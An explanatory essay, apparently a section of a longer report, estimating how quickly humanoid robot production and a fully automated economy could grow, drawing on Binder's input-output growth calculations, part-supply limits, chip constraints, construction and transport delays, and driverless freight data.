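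Suppliers can also expand. Making reducers requires tolerances of micrometres but no clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think output could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and could grow 10-fold to 30-fold with a shock. Growing 10-fold to 30-fold over three years would mean multiplying output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, similar to the growth in American fighter production during the war. Other parts would then run short as well. Present supplies of torque sensors are enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, so making 10 million a year would require eight times as many sensors.

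In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd reaches a far higher number by comparing the weights of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kilograms each, for a total of 135 billion kilograms. If car factories converted half of that capacity by weight to making 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it is possible in under five years.

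A car's weight is weak evidence of how many precise joints its factory could make. A billion humanoids with 22 reducers each would need 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times present production, and a car plant's presses and paint shops would not help make them. Todd acknowledges that a particular part might become the bottleneck. His figure is a reasonable guess at how much metalworking and assembly the car industry could eventually offer, but the supply of reducers is a better guide to the first few years.

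In a discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter assumed that robot production would grow tenfold a year for five years, from 10,000 to a billion. His wartime comparison supports a smaller number. He recalled that production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. Two tenfold years followed by three doublings would raise robot production to 8 million.

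### What factories could be making by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière used factory times and part supplies to estimate ranges for production at the end of 2030, again assuming a shock at the end of 2027. These ranges are yearly rates at that date, so total production in 2030 would be lower.

| Type | Achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | over 15 million |
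| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid ranges are lower than the 10 to 30 million implied by wartime growth rates because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They also follow the reducer forecasts closely, since four times today's limit is 2 million robots and 10 to 30 times is 5 to 15 million. The 5 million estimate therefore depends on reducer output growing tenfold in three years.

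All these figures assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build other robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past expansions. Planning and supplier management would probably speed up most, while concrete would still need time to set and machine tools would need testing.

### Robots beside the manual workforce

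A robot that works 20 hours a day, with four hours for charging and repairs, works 140 hours a week. A person works 43 on average, so one robot could do the work of about 3.3 people if it matched their speed and skill. The table applies this ratio to the 2.6 billion people who do mostly physical work. It assumes that humanoid production grows smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and that no robots wear out.

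| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Humanoids built by then | Equivalent workers | Share of manual workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.1 million | 7 million | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 3.3 million | 11 million | 0.4% |
| 5 million | 4.7 million | 15 million | 0.6% |
| 10 million | 7.7 million | 25 million | 1.0% |

These shares are probably too high, because most production would come late in the period, after the new factories opened. Even the 75 million humanoids from the six-month doubling would do the work of only about 245 million people in 2031, or 9% of the manual workforce.

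Customers may not put every robot to work immediately, either. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability, or at most 53 minutes of downtime a year, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Agility has reached that level only in specific applications. Safety rules for industrial machines also apply to humanoids from the start. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* compares humanoid robots with Waymo's driverless taxis, which work well but will still take years to replace most taxis with drivers.

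Directed human labour could therefore add far more to physical output in these years than humanoids could. If AI advice made the world's manual workers just 1% more productive, the gain would equal the work of 26 million people, about as much as the whole fleet in the table's last row. If their productivity rose 2.5-fold, which is the low estimate, the gain would be 150 times as large. An error in the number of robots would therefore affect a forecast of physical output up to 2030 much less than an error in how far people would follow AI's instructions or how much more they would produce by doing so.

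## Calculating how fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Once robots can build factories, power stations and more robots, growth in physical output depends on how quickly equipment can make more equipment, rather than on the number of human workers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This rate, now known as the von Neumann growth rate, is the upper limit for a given set of production methods. Actual growth would be lower because people consume part of what an economy makes.

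### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy that makes only one good and uses it both as a material and as equipment. Each unit of yearly output uses up a units of the good as inputs. It also requires k units as capital, which wears out at a rate of d a year. After inputs, 1 − a units remain from each unit of output. The economy uses d × k of this to replace worn-out capital and adds the rest to its stock. The stock is k units for each unit of yearly output, so dividing by k gives the growth rate:

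g = (1 − a)/k − d

If a = 0.4, k = 1 and d = 0.1, then g is 0.5 a year and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

The amount of capital per unit of output, k, has the largest effect on growth. Running the same machines twice as many hours a week lowers k to 0.5, which raises growth to 1.1 a year if machines wear out with age, or 1.0 if they wear out with use.

The formula leaves out human labour because robots and computers, which count as capital, do all the work. Today's economy can't grow this way because there would be nobody to staff new factories. According to Binder, people therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

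Using a robot's payback time as the doubling time gives far too fast a growth rate. A $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock earns about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But this calculation values the robot's work at human wages, which would fall if robots were plentiful, and it leaves out the machine tools, buildings and power stations that robots need to make anything.

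### Two industries, solved by hand

With many industries, each letter in the formula becomes a table of numbers, or matrix. The columns are industries and the rows are the goods they use:

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output.
- A shows how much of each good an industry uses up per unit of its output.
- K shows how much of each good it must hold as capital per unit of yearly output.
- D shows how much of each good it needs every year to replace worn-out capital, again per unit of output.

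If nobody consumes anything and all industries grow at the same rate g, output must cover inputs, replacements and new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The table gives invented figures for an economy that makes machines and energy. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| | Per machine made a year | Per unit of energy made a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used up (A) | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Machines held as capital (K) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
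| Machines replaced each year (D) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year, which takes 45 units of energy. The energy industry uses a tenth of its own output, so it must produce 50 units. The machine industry has 50 machines and the energy industry has 75, for a total of 125. Of the 100 new machines, 12.5 replace worn-out ones and 87.5 add to the stock. The growth rate is 87.5 / 125 = 0.7 a year, so the economy doubles in just under a year.

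Now suppose households use another 90 units of energy. The energy industry then needs 225 machines to produce 150 units, which brings the total to 275 machines. Of the same 100 new machines, 27.5 now serve as replacements and only 72.5 add to the total, so growth falls to 0.26 a year if household use grows along with everything else. Growth is slower because more than half of the machines now supply households instead of making more machines, although every industry is as efficient as before.

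For hundreds of industries, a computer solves the same problem. Rearranging the equation gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹ K x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. So 1/g is an eigenvalue, a number by which a matrix scales a particular list without altering its proportions. Such a matrix usually has several eigenvalues, but only the largest goes with outputs that are all positive. It gives the growth rate, and its list x gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

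### The result for the United States

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), set out his full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series. He used the American input-output tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and kept the 398 for which the tables include both the industry and its main product.

To fill in K, he divided each industry's stock of equipment and buildings by its yearly output, then split the stock into about 60 types of asset, such as trucks and metalworking machines. For D, he used official estimates that equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and structures 2% to 4%. Private industry also depends on public roads, water systems and power plants, so he added these, which raised total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

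Most factories stand idle for part of the week, so Binder calculated growth at four levels of utilisation. "Full production" means running at capacity within existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. In the last row, factories never stop. The table shows the yearly growth rate if labour were free, if robots and computing cost as much as his central estimate, and if they cost ten times that.

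| Utilisation | Free labour | Central cost | Tenfold cost | Doubling time at central cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

These are continuous rates, so 0.56 means output rises 75% in a year and 0.79 means it rises 120%. They leave out construction delays and natural resource depletion, both of which would lower them. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. The emergency row is the safer choice, because nobody has run a whole economy without stopping for repairs. If machines wore out in proportion to their use, the emergency rate would fall by only about 0.025.

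The figures for other rich countries are similar. Using coarser data with 45 industries and assuming free labour, Binder got rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. He set aside higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems with their statistics. He found no reliable data for China, which is a serious gap because China makes most of the world's humanoid robots.

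The fastest-growing economy would have a very different mix of industries from today's. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Making robots would account for only 1.4% of output, and running data centres for 0.5%.

### Why expensive robots slow growth less than expected

In the central estimate, a robot body costs $30,000. It works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four full-time workers who each earn $70,000 a year. That comes to about 10 cents of robot capital per dollar of yearly wages. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces 130 workers, which adds about 5 cents.

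Binder's table shows that a tenfold increase in these costs would cut the growth rate by about 40%, lengthening the doubling time at current utilisation from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder writes that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly, but a 40% fall is significant, even if it is small relative to the change in costs.

This is because robots and computers are a small part of the capital an economy has to reproduce. The inverse of the growth rate, 1/g, is roughly the number of years of output tied up in that capital, after allowing for wear. At emergency utilisation it is 1.18 years with free labour and 1.27 years at the central cost, so replacing human labour adds only 0.09 years. At ten times the central cost, it would add 0.9 years, bringing the total to about 2.1 years and the growth rate to 0.48, close to the 0.46 in the table. By the same rule, at a hundred times the central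 cost, growth would fall to about 0.1 a year and the economy would take seven years to double.

Computing costs could easily be ten times higher than the central estimate. Binder assumes that a server performs 30 × 10^15 operations a second, but its eight H100s reach about 16 × 10^15 in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. The higher figure applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. At the lower speed and the 15% utilisation assumed earlier, a server would replace about 10 workers instead of 130.

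However, Binder also assumes that a worker needs 10^15 operations a second, based on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Epoch AI's count of tokens implies about a twentieth of that, which more than cancels the corrections. The central cost is therefore a reasonable middle value, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A lower cost would make little difference, because even free labour raises growth only to 0.85.

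### Getting there from today's economy

No existing economy could start growing at these rates straight away, because it has too few of the industries that make machines. A simple model shows roughly how long the change would take. Suppose investors put a fixed share f of GDP into a new, fully automated sector each year. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If S is its capital and Y is the GDP of the existing economy, which stays constant, then

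dS/dt = gS + fY

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

S = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If each dollar of GDP requires v dollars of capital, total output has doubled when S = vY. Solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gv/f) / g

This example uses g = 0.56 and v = 3, which is roughly the American ratio when housing and public assets are included. About 13% of American GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing. If all of this went to the automated sector, output would double in 4.7 years. Doubling would take 9.2 years with 1% of GDP and 13.3 years with 0.1%. Doubling takes less than three times as long with 1/130 of the investment because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

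This model assumes that any dollar of GDP can buy whatever the automated sector needs, but a country that suddenly wanted ten times as many machine tools couldn't get them by spending less on restaurants. Binder therefore also modelled the transition industry by industry, using 71 broader industries to keep the calculation manageable. In this version, a planner decides what each industry builds, no industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and household consumption stays at today's level.

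The planner's best strategy is to build up machinery, metals and construction first, and switch to other goods only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because it resembles taking a detour to reach a fast road. The table shows how many years utility output, mainly electricity, takes to reach each multiple of today's level.

| Scenario | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
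| Free labour, current utilisation | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Central labour cost, current utilisation | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Central labour cost, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At current utilisation, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy has nearly reached its maximum growth rate, which in this coarser model is one doubling every 1.3 years.

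Electricity is a good measure of overall growth because every industry uses it. It is also the slowest of the essential industries to expand, since power stations need a lot of capital and already make up a large part of the economy. Machinery output starts so low that it can double within months, so using the growth of machinery or robots to estimate the growth of the whole economy would put the end of the transition years too early.

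Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of today's capital is housing, which can't make anything, and most of the rest produces things people need.

The model measures time from the point when AI and robots can do all the work, so the table gives no calendar dates. The model assumes that the planner invests perfectly from the first day, while real investors might take a year or two to believe that the robots work. On the other hand, the first fully capable AI will probably arrive in an economy with more robots and chip factories than the one in the 2017 data.

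### How much an economy would reinvest

An economy grows at the maximum rate only if it reinvests all its output, which no society would do for long. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The goods available to people would double just as fast, so a high savings rate needn't mean hardship once growth is under way.

Economists often estimate savings with the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate in that model is (g − ρ)/η, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2. With g = 0.79 and ρ = 0.01, growth would be 0.78 a year if η is 1 and 0.39 if η is 2, which gives a doubling time of 11 to 21 months. A high risk of war or catastrophe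 would raise ρ and lower both growth rates, because people would have less reason to save.

Rivalry could push savings up. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries with a maximum growth rate of 0.8. If one saves everything and the other saves half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

The savings rate matters less during the transition. At emergency utilisation, electricity output doubles in 2.6 years if the economy invests 50% of GDP and in 3.8 years if it invests 30%. Even at 20%, close to what the United States invests now, doubling takes less than six years. Investing more than about 70% doesn't shorten the doubling time, because the machinery industries can't expand any faster.

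### Production methods suited to cheap labour

All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. Binder expects considerably faster growth once firms can change their methods. In the third part of his series, he puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. This range already allows for construction delays. With the 2017 methods, those delays reduce the growth rate at emergency utilisation to 0.68 a year.

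The most certain gain comes from removing whatever is needed only for human workers, such as offices, personnel departments and drivers' cabs. This alone raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Managing every factory nearly as well as the best ones, building cheaper equipment and using more labour with less machinery would together raise it to 1.28.

Cheaper equipment can raise the growth rate even if it wears out sooner. In the one-good economy above, suppose a flimsier design needs 20% less capital but wears out at 15% a year instead of 10%. Growth rises from 0.5 to 0.6/0.8 − 0.15 = 0.6. At today's interest rates, though, the flimsier design would be the worse choice. The yearly cost of capital is k × (interest rate + d), which at 5% interest is 0.15 for the sturdy design and 0.16 for the flimsy one.

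Binder also found that the maximum growth rate of the American economy, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. For decades, firms have replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. When robots make labour cheap, the older methods become attractive again. Using a computer to select the best methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, and adding most of the other improvements, raises the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

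The evidence for these gains is much weaker than for the one-year doubling. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare across the decades. Anthropic's model Claude estimated how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and Binder had no measurements to check those estimates against. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest doubling time that known methods might allow than to a likely value. A doubling time of about nine months, which follows from the rate of 0.88, has firmer support.

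### Other estimates of the doubling time

*The AI Industrial Explosion* lists several other studies that reached a similar result by assuming full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that robots could double about once a year. The doubling time for robots can differ from that of the whole economy. Shipments of humanoid robots currently double in under seven months, but makers can buy parts and electricity from a far larger economy. Once robots do most physical work, their numbers can't keep growing faster than the supply of metal, power and factories. Binder's transition model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, by which time they double roughly yearly.

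Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as technology improves. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, more slowly than AI software does. An economy that doubles once a year grows 16-fold in four years. If its growth rate also doubles smoothly over those four years, it grows 55-fold, and if the rate doubles every two years, it grows about 400-fold. The last two figures assume that all equipment improves as fast as robots do, which is optimistic, since older technologies such as furnaces and power lines probably improve more slowly.

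Hanson (2001), also on the list, used a growth model of the whole economy in which machines gradually take over human jobs. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed such models and concluded that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating only research might not. Their conclusion supports the direction of Binder's result more than the exact number. These models also need an assumption about how much capital it takes to produce a unit of output, so estimates that start from today's ratio of capital to output will tend to agree.

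A 1980 NASA study sketched a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon that would use lunar soil and sunlight to build a copy of itself in about a year. Counting tonnes and machine hours avoids the problems of using prices. However, the one-year figure was a design goal, and nobody has built such a factory.

The engineering approach also shows the importance of closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. If a factory could make 96% of its mass, growing from 100 tonnes to a million would still require 40,000 tonnes of parts from elsewhere, probably including the computer chips.

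An engineer who commented on Binder's series on LessWrong estimated that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate its own equipment in about a year. He estimated that this would fall to five weeks if the shop ran day and night and made everything a fifth of the normal size, since many machining steps are quicker on small parts. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and someone would eventually have to build full-sized goods.

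### What the dollar figures can hide

Binder uses 2017 dollars in place of physical quantities, but the choice of prices doesn't affect the steady growth rate. If the price of energy doubled in the two-industry example, each dollar's worth of machines would use 0.9 dollars of energy instead of 0.45, but each dollar's worth of energy would need only 0.75 dollars of machines. The economy would still hold 125 machines for every 100 it makes a year, and growth would still be 0.7.

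That holds only if a dollar buys the same thing for every customer. An aircraft maker and a drinks company both buy aluminium, but the aircraft alloys cost more and need different equipment. The error is small if each industry's customers stay roughly the same, but it could be large in an economy where machinery's share of output has grown 16-fold.

In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented input-output tables, used them to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. This was an easier problem because the American economy changed much less in those five years than it would in an industrial explosion.

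Using average capital figures for groups of industries may be a more serious problem. The production data cover 398 industries, but the capital data cover only about 70, so each of the 398 gets the average for its group. The calculation therefore treats an advanced chip factory as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than an ordinary electronics factory, when it needs far more.

Binder's checks show that coarser data slightly lower the calculated growth rate. With free labour, the American rate is 0.61 with 398 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.54 with the 45-industry international data. This suggests that averaging industries together doesn't generally inflate the estimate. However, even the finest tables group many tools together, so the checks can't rule out a shortage of one essential tool.

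Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a conversation with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the calculation gives only a maximum rate. A forecast would also require estimating whether AI will be able to do all the work, and whether people will want and permit so much building.

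### Would advanced chips hold everything back?

Commenters on LessWrong argued that advanced chips would be the main obstacle. They doubted that chip production could double every year with current technology, however much money people spent, because the process is extremely complex and the equipment takes a long time to make. One conceded that a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings.

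Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even with pessimistic assumptions about their cost. An economy that has already adapted to fast growth can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories at once. He agreed that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that his model might miss the problem because chips are part of a larger industry. Another possibility raised in the discussion is that older chips would be enough for many purposes, since they don't need the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML makes.

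Both sides have a point, because Binder was describing steady growth and the commenters were mostly worried about reaching it. But an input's small share of total cost is poor evidence that it can't become a bottleneck. If every robot needs an advanced chip and chip output can grow only 15% a year, the number of robots will eventually grow at 15% too, even if chips make up a tiny share of the economy.

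How soon this would happen depends largely on how much computing each robot needs. A robot that works around the clock and needs 10^15 operations a second would use about 3.3 H100-equivalents running at 15% of their 8-bit peak. The 20 million robots in year four of the transition model would then need 67 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips that vendors will have sold by the end of 2026 on current trends. If each robot needed a twentieth as much computing, they would need 3.3 million H100-equivalents. For 300 million robots, the higher requirement comes to a billion H100-equivalents and the lower one to 50 million, which is about as large as the projected stock at the end of 2026.

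Better software could make up for slow growth in chip factories. An economy growing at 0.79 a year needs 2.2 times as many robots each year. If chip output grew 15% a year and each robot needed half as much computing every year, the chips could run 2.3 times as many robots each year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. That would be just enough if the trend continued and applied to robots. Factories could also use simpler machines with cheaper chips for repetitive work.

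Chips therefore seem unlikely to stop the first doubling, but they could well slow later ones. To settle this, someone would have to rerun the model with advanced chips, lithography machines and their special optics separated from the rest of the electronics industry, each with its own capital and lead time. That would require data on how quickly ASML and its suppliers could expand if money and skilled labour were unlimited. Measuring how much computing a robot uses in a full day of useful factory work would also help, because current estimates of this differ far more than estimates of how fast chip production can grow.

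## Accounting for transport and construction delays

Binder's central growth rate of 0.79 a year assumes that machines and buildings start producing as soon as industry has made the materials for them. But goods spend weeks in transit, and a factory takes months or years to build. Steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing, so these delays would substantially slow an economy that could otherwise double in under a year.

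### Why the same delay costs more when growth is fast

Suppose all capital enters service a time L after industry makes it. If the economy grows at a continuous rate g, it will need e^(gL) times as much new capital after time L as it needs now, and it must make that larger amount from today's output. The delay therefore has the same effect as multiplying the capital needed per unit of output by e^(gL).

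A one-year delay raises the capital requirement by 3% when growth is 3%, but by 120% when the growth rate is 0.79.

Growth is inversely proportional to the capital requirement, so the rate with delay is 0.79 divided by e^(gL), or

g × e^(gL) = 0.79

Since g appears twice, the easiest way to solve for it is to guess a value and use each result as the next guess. For a delay of half a year, starting from 0.79 gives 0.79 / e^0.395 = 0.53. The next results are 0.61 and 0.58, and the answer settles at 0.59. The delay therefore lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 14.

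With a one-year delay, the growth rate is 0.49 per year. With a two-year delay, it is 0.37, and output doubles in 22 months. Each extra month of delay lowers the growth rate by less than the one before because the economy is growing more slowly. Measured capital costs also include the interest that investors pay during construction, so the exponent should strictly use g minus the interest rate. At 5% interest, this changes 0.59 only to 0.60.

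The delay L is shorter than the construction time because builders add materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the first steel goes unused for a year and the last machine for almost no time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore sets L at about half the construction time.

Davidson and Hadshar give transport and construction delays as one reason industry would grow more slowly than AI improves. Robots take longer to make more robots than AI systems take to make better AI.

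### Separate delays for buildings and equipment

Binder calculated the growth rate with different delays for construction and for everything else, which he calls equipment. The table uses his central costs and emergency utilisation.

| Equipment delay | Buildings: none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
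| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A six-month delay for everything gives 0.58, almost the same result as the simple equation. Construction makes up about half of all capital, so a given delay has roughly the same effect whether it applies to construction or to other capital.

Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months, which corresponds to a delay of up to three months. With five weeks allowed for equipment, the growth rate would be about 0.70. Most factories now take one to two years, which corresponds to a delay of six months to a year and a growth rate of 0.66 to 0.59. The slower figures are safer to use for the early years, when builders would still be learning to use robots.

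Delays also offset part of the gain from running factories for more hours. In a version of the calculation that includes costlier mining and fuel, Binder assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. These delays cut growth by 12% at today's utilisation, but by 21% if factories run continuously.

### Delays during the first doubling

Delays slow the first doubling most. Binder's industry-by-industry model gives the following times, in years, for electricity output to double, depending on the delay and the share of GDP invested.

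| Share of GDP invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With no limit on investment, a half-year delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, because the economy has to build machinery factories before it can build most of the power stations, and the delay applies to each round of construction. The delay adds only half a year to the second doubling, which takes 1.9 years instead of 1.4.

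Binder's central estimate of four to five years assumes an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years. He bases this on delays of 0.5 years for construction and 0.1 years for equipment. Their average is 0.3 years, the bottom of his range, so the range is already somewhat cautious. He also makes the cautious assumption that no projects are under way at the start, although a real economy always has some power stations half built.

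The model applies the same delay to every industry. Large power stations take longer to build than most factories, so if the new electricity came mainly from them, the one-year column would be a better guide.

### Waiting in a queue and waiting for the work

Buyers of power equipment currently wait far longer than any delay in these tables. For most of that wait, their orders are queued at the manufacturer and hardly any steel or copper sits unused. This queueing time shouldn't go into the equation for g, which covers only the time between making something and using it.

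The length of a queue in years is the number of orders ahead divided by yearly output. A manufacturer that has 300 turbines on order and finishes 100 a year has a three-year queue. Doubling its output would cut the queue to 18 months, even if each turbine still took as long to build.

Older lead times help to separate time spent waiting in the queue from time spent building. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that high-power transformers took about 50 weeks to arrive in 2021 and 120 in 2024. Power Magazine gives an average of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 for the units that connect power stations to the grid. If building a transformer takes no longer than it did in 2021, at least 78 of the 128 weeks are spent in the queue. According to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), the wait for high-capacity units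 has since reached up to four years.

The table applies the same method to gas turbines, using lead times from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The last three rows are rough, rounded figures, accurate enough only to show what takes up the time.

| Equipment | Total wait | Time to build | What fills the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 2.5 years | up to 1 year | Order book |
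| Large gas turbines | 5 years | up to 2 years | Order book |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 1 to 1.5 years | most of the wait | Order book |
| Large cargo ships | about 3 years | about 1 year | Order book |
| New copper mines | 15 years or more | 2 to 4 years | Exploration, permits and finance |

Setting L to the full 128 weeks would cut growth to 0.34 a year. A building time of 50 weeks, which means a delay of about 25 weeks, would give 0.59. But even 25 weeks is much longer than the average of one month that Binder assumes for equipment. If all equipment were as slow to make as transformers, growth with a six-month delay for buildings would be 0.58 instead of about 0.66.

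Some orders in the queue may also be precautionary. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers and utilities reserving production slots ever further ahead. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. If some buyers later cancel, the others will wait less than the order books suggest.

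The queues still limit growth, because a power station can't deliver electricity without its transformer. More transformer factories would help, but they need materials too. The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* reports that only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores. Wood Mackenzie expects waits for gas turbines to start falling by 2027 as new factories open.

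### How much freight AI could move

Time in transit is a minor part of the delay. A sea voyage of 15,000 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour takes three weeks, which at a growth rate of 0.59 raises the effective cost of the cargo by about 3%. A shortage of transport would do more damage, because factories can't use materials that haven't arrived. The capacity that AI could run is

tonne-kilometres a year = vehicles × share able to run without people × hours moving × speed × average load

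The average load has to include empty trips. A lorry that carries 20 tonnes one way and returns empty averages 10.

Automation could speed up lorries the most because their drivers need rest. American rules allow a driver at most 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break. Aurora (2026), a company that develops self-driving lorries, has approved its system to drive the 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix without a driver. It claims that this can cut the journey time nearly in half. At 60 miles an hour, the driving takes 16.7 hours. A lone driver also needs the 10-hour rest and a half-hour break, which brings the total to 27.2 hours. The saving is therefore closer to 39%.

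The gain over a year could be larger. Aurora (2025) reported that its busiest driverless lorry covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month, twice the industry's average rate. An average lorry therefore covers about 108,000 miles, or 174,000 kilometres, a year. At 80 kilometres an hour, it drives six hours a day. With an average load of 15 tonnes, it provides 2.6 million tonne-kilometres a year. A lorry that drove 20 hours a day would provide 8.8 million, and a million of these could do about 7% as much freight work as all the world's ships.

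Time spent loading reduces the hours a lorry can drive each day. The next table assumes trips of 400 kilometres, which take five hours to drive, and 20 hours a day for driving and loading combined.

| Time at both ends of each trip | Trips per day | Hours driving per day | Gain over a lorry with a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 | 16.7 | 2.8 times |
| 4 hours | 2.2 | 11.1 | 1.9 times |
| 8 hours | 1.5 | 7.7 | 1.3 times |

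The middle row is close to what Aurora's busiest lorry achieved in a single month, about 12 hours a day at this speed. A whole fleet would probably do worse.

Adding lorries can also lengthen the time each one spends at either end of its trip. A loading bay that needs two hours per lorry can serve 12 a day, whether or not they have drivers. If 24 arrive every day, the queue keeps growing until someone adds a second bay or loads faster. Swapping a full trailer for an empty one would cut the stop to about an hour, but it requires more trailers and yard space. Aurora reports that growing traffic has already lengthened pick-up times at Laredo, Texas, which handles about 40% of freight between the United States and Mexico.

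Warehouse robots could shorten these stops. Amazon had more than a million of them in 2025, but most move shelves and parcels inside the building, and people still load many of the lorries. Some ports have used automated cranes and vehicles for decades, but only a few dozen of the world's container terminals have them, and those terminals haven't consistently handled ships faster than conventional ones.

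Ports matter especially because ships gain little from sailing without crews. Crews work in shifts, so ships already sail day and night. The world's fleet has a capacity of 2.4 billion tonnes and carries 120 trillion tonne-kilometres a year, which is equivalent to each ship sailing 50,000 kilometres fully loaded. A ship that sailed full all year at 25 kilometres an hour would cover 219,000 kilometres. Much of the difference comes from time in port and empty return voyages, which automation at sea doesn't change.

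### Driverless freight in 2025 and 2026

Almost no lorries can yet run without people. In late 2025, according to Trucking Dive, Aurora had five driverless lorries making regular deliveries and had covered just over 100,000 driverless miles. An observer still rode along because Paccar, which built the lorries, was worried about prototype parts. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Atlas Energy Solutions was using 10 driverless lorries from another developer, Kodiak.

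Aurora has since moved to a new model designed to run without an observer. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) said it could put hundreds of driverless lorries on the road by the end of the year. But finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late hardware deliveries and checks on components then slowed assembly.

RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $3 million, three times that of a year earlier. If customers pay about $2 a mile, that revenue represents 1.5 million miles, about as far as 55 ordinary lorries drive in a quarter.

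Driverless lorries have also lost time to bad weather, which Aurora says constrained its operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. If its lorries had stayed parked for all of that time, the 11.1 hours a day in the table would have fallen to 6.7, barely more than for a lorry with a driver. The company says its newer software can drive in rain, fog and heavy wind, which would recover much of the lost time.

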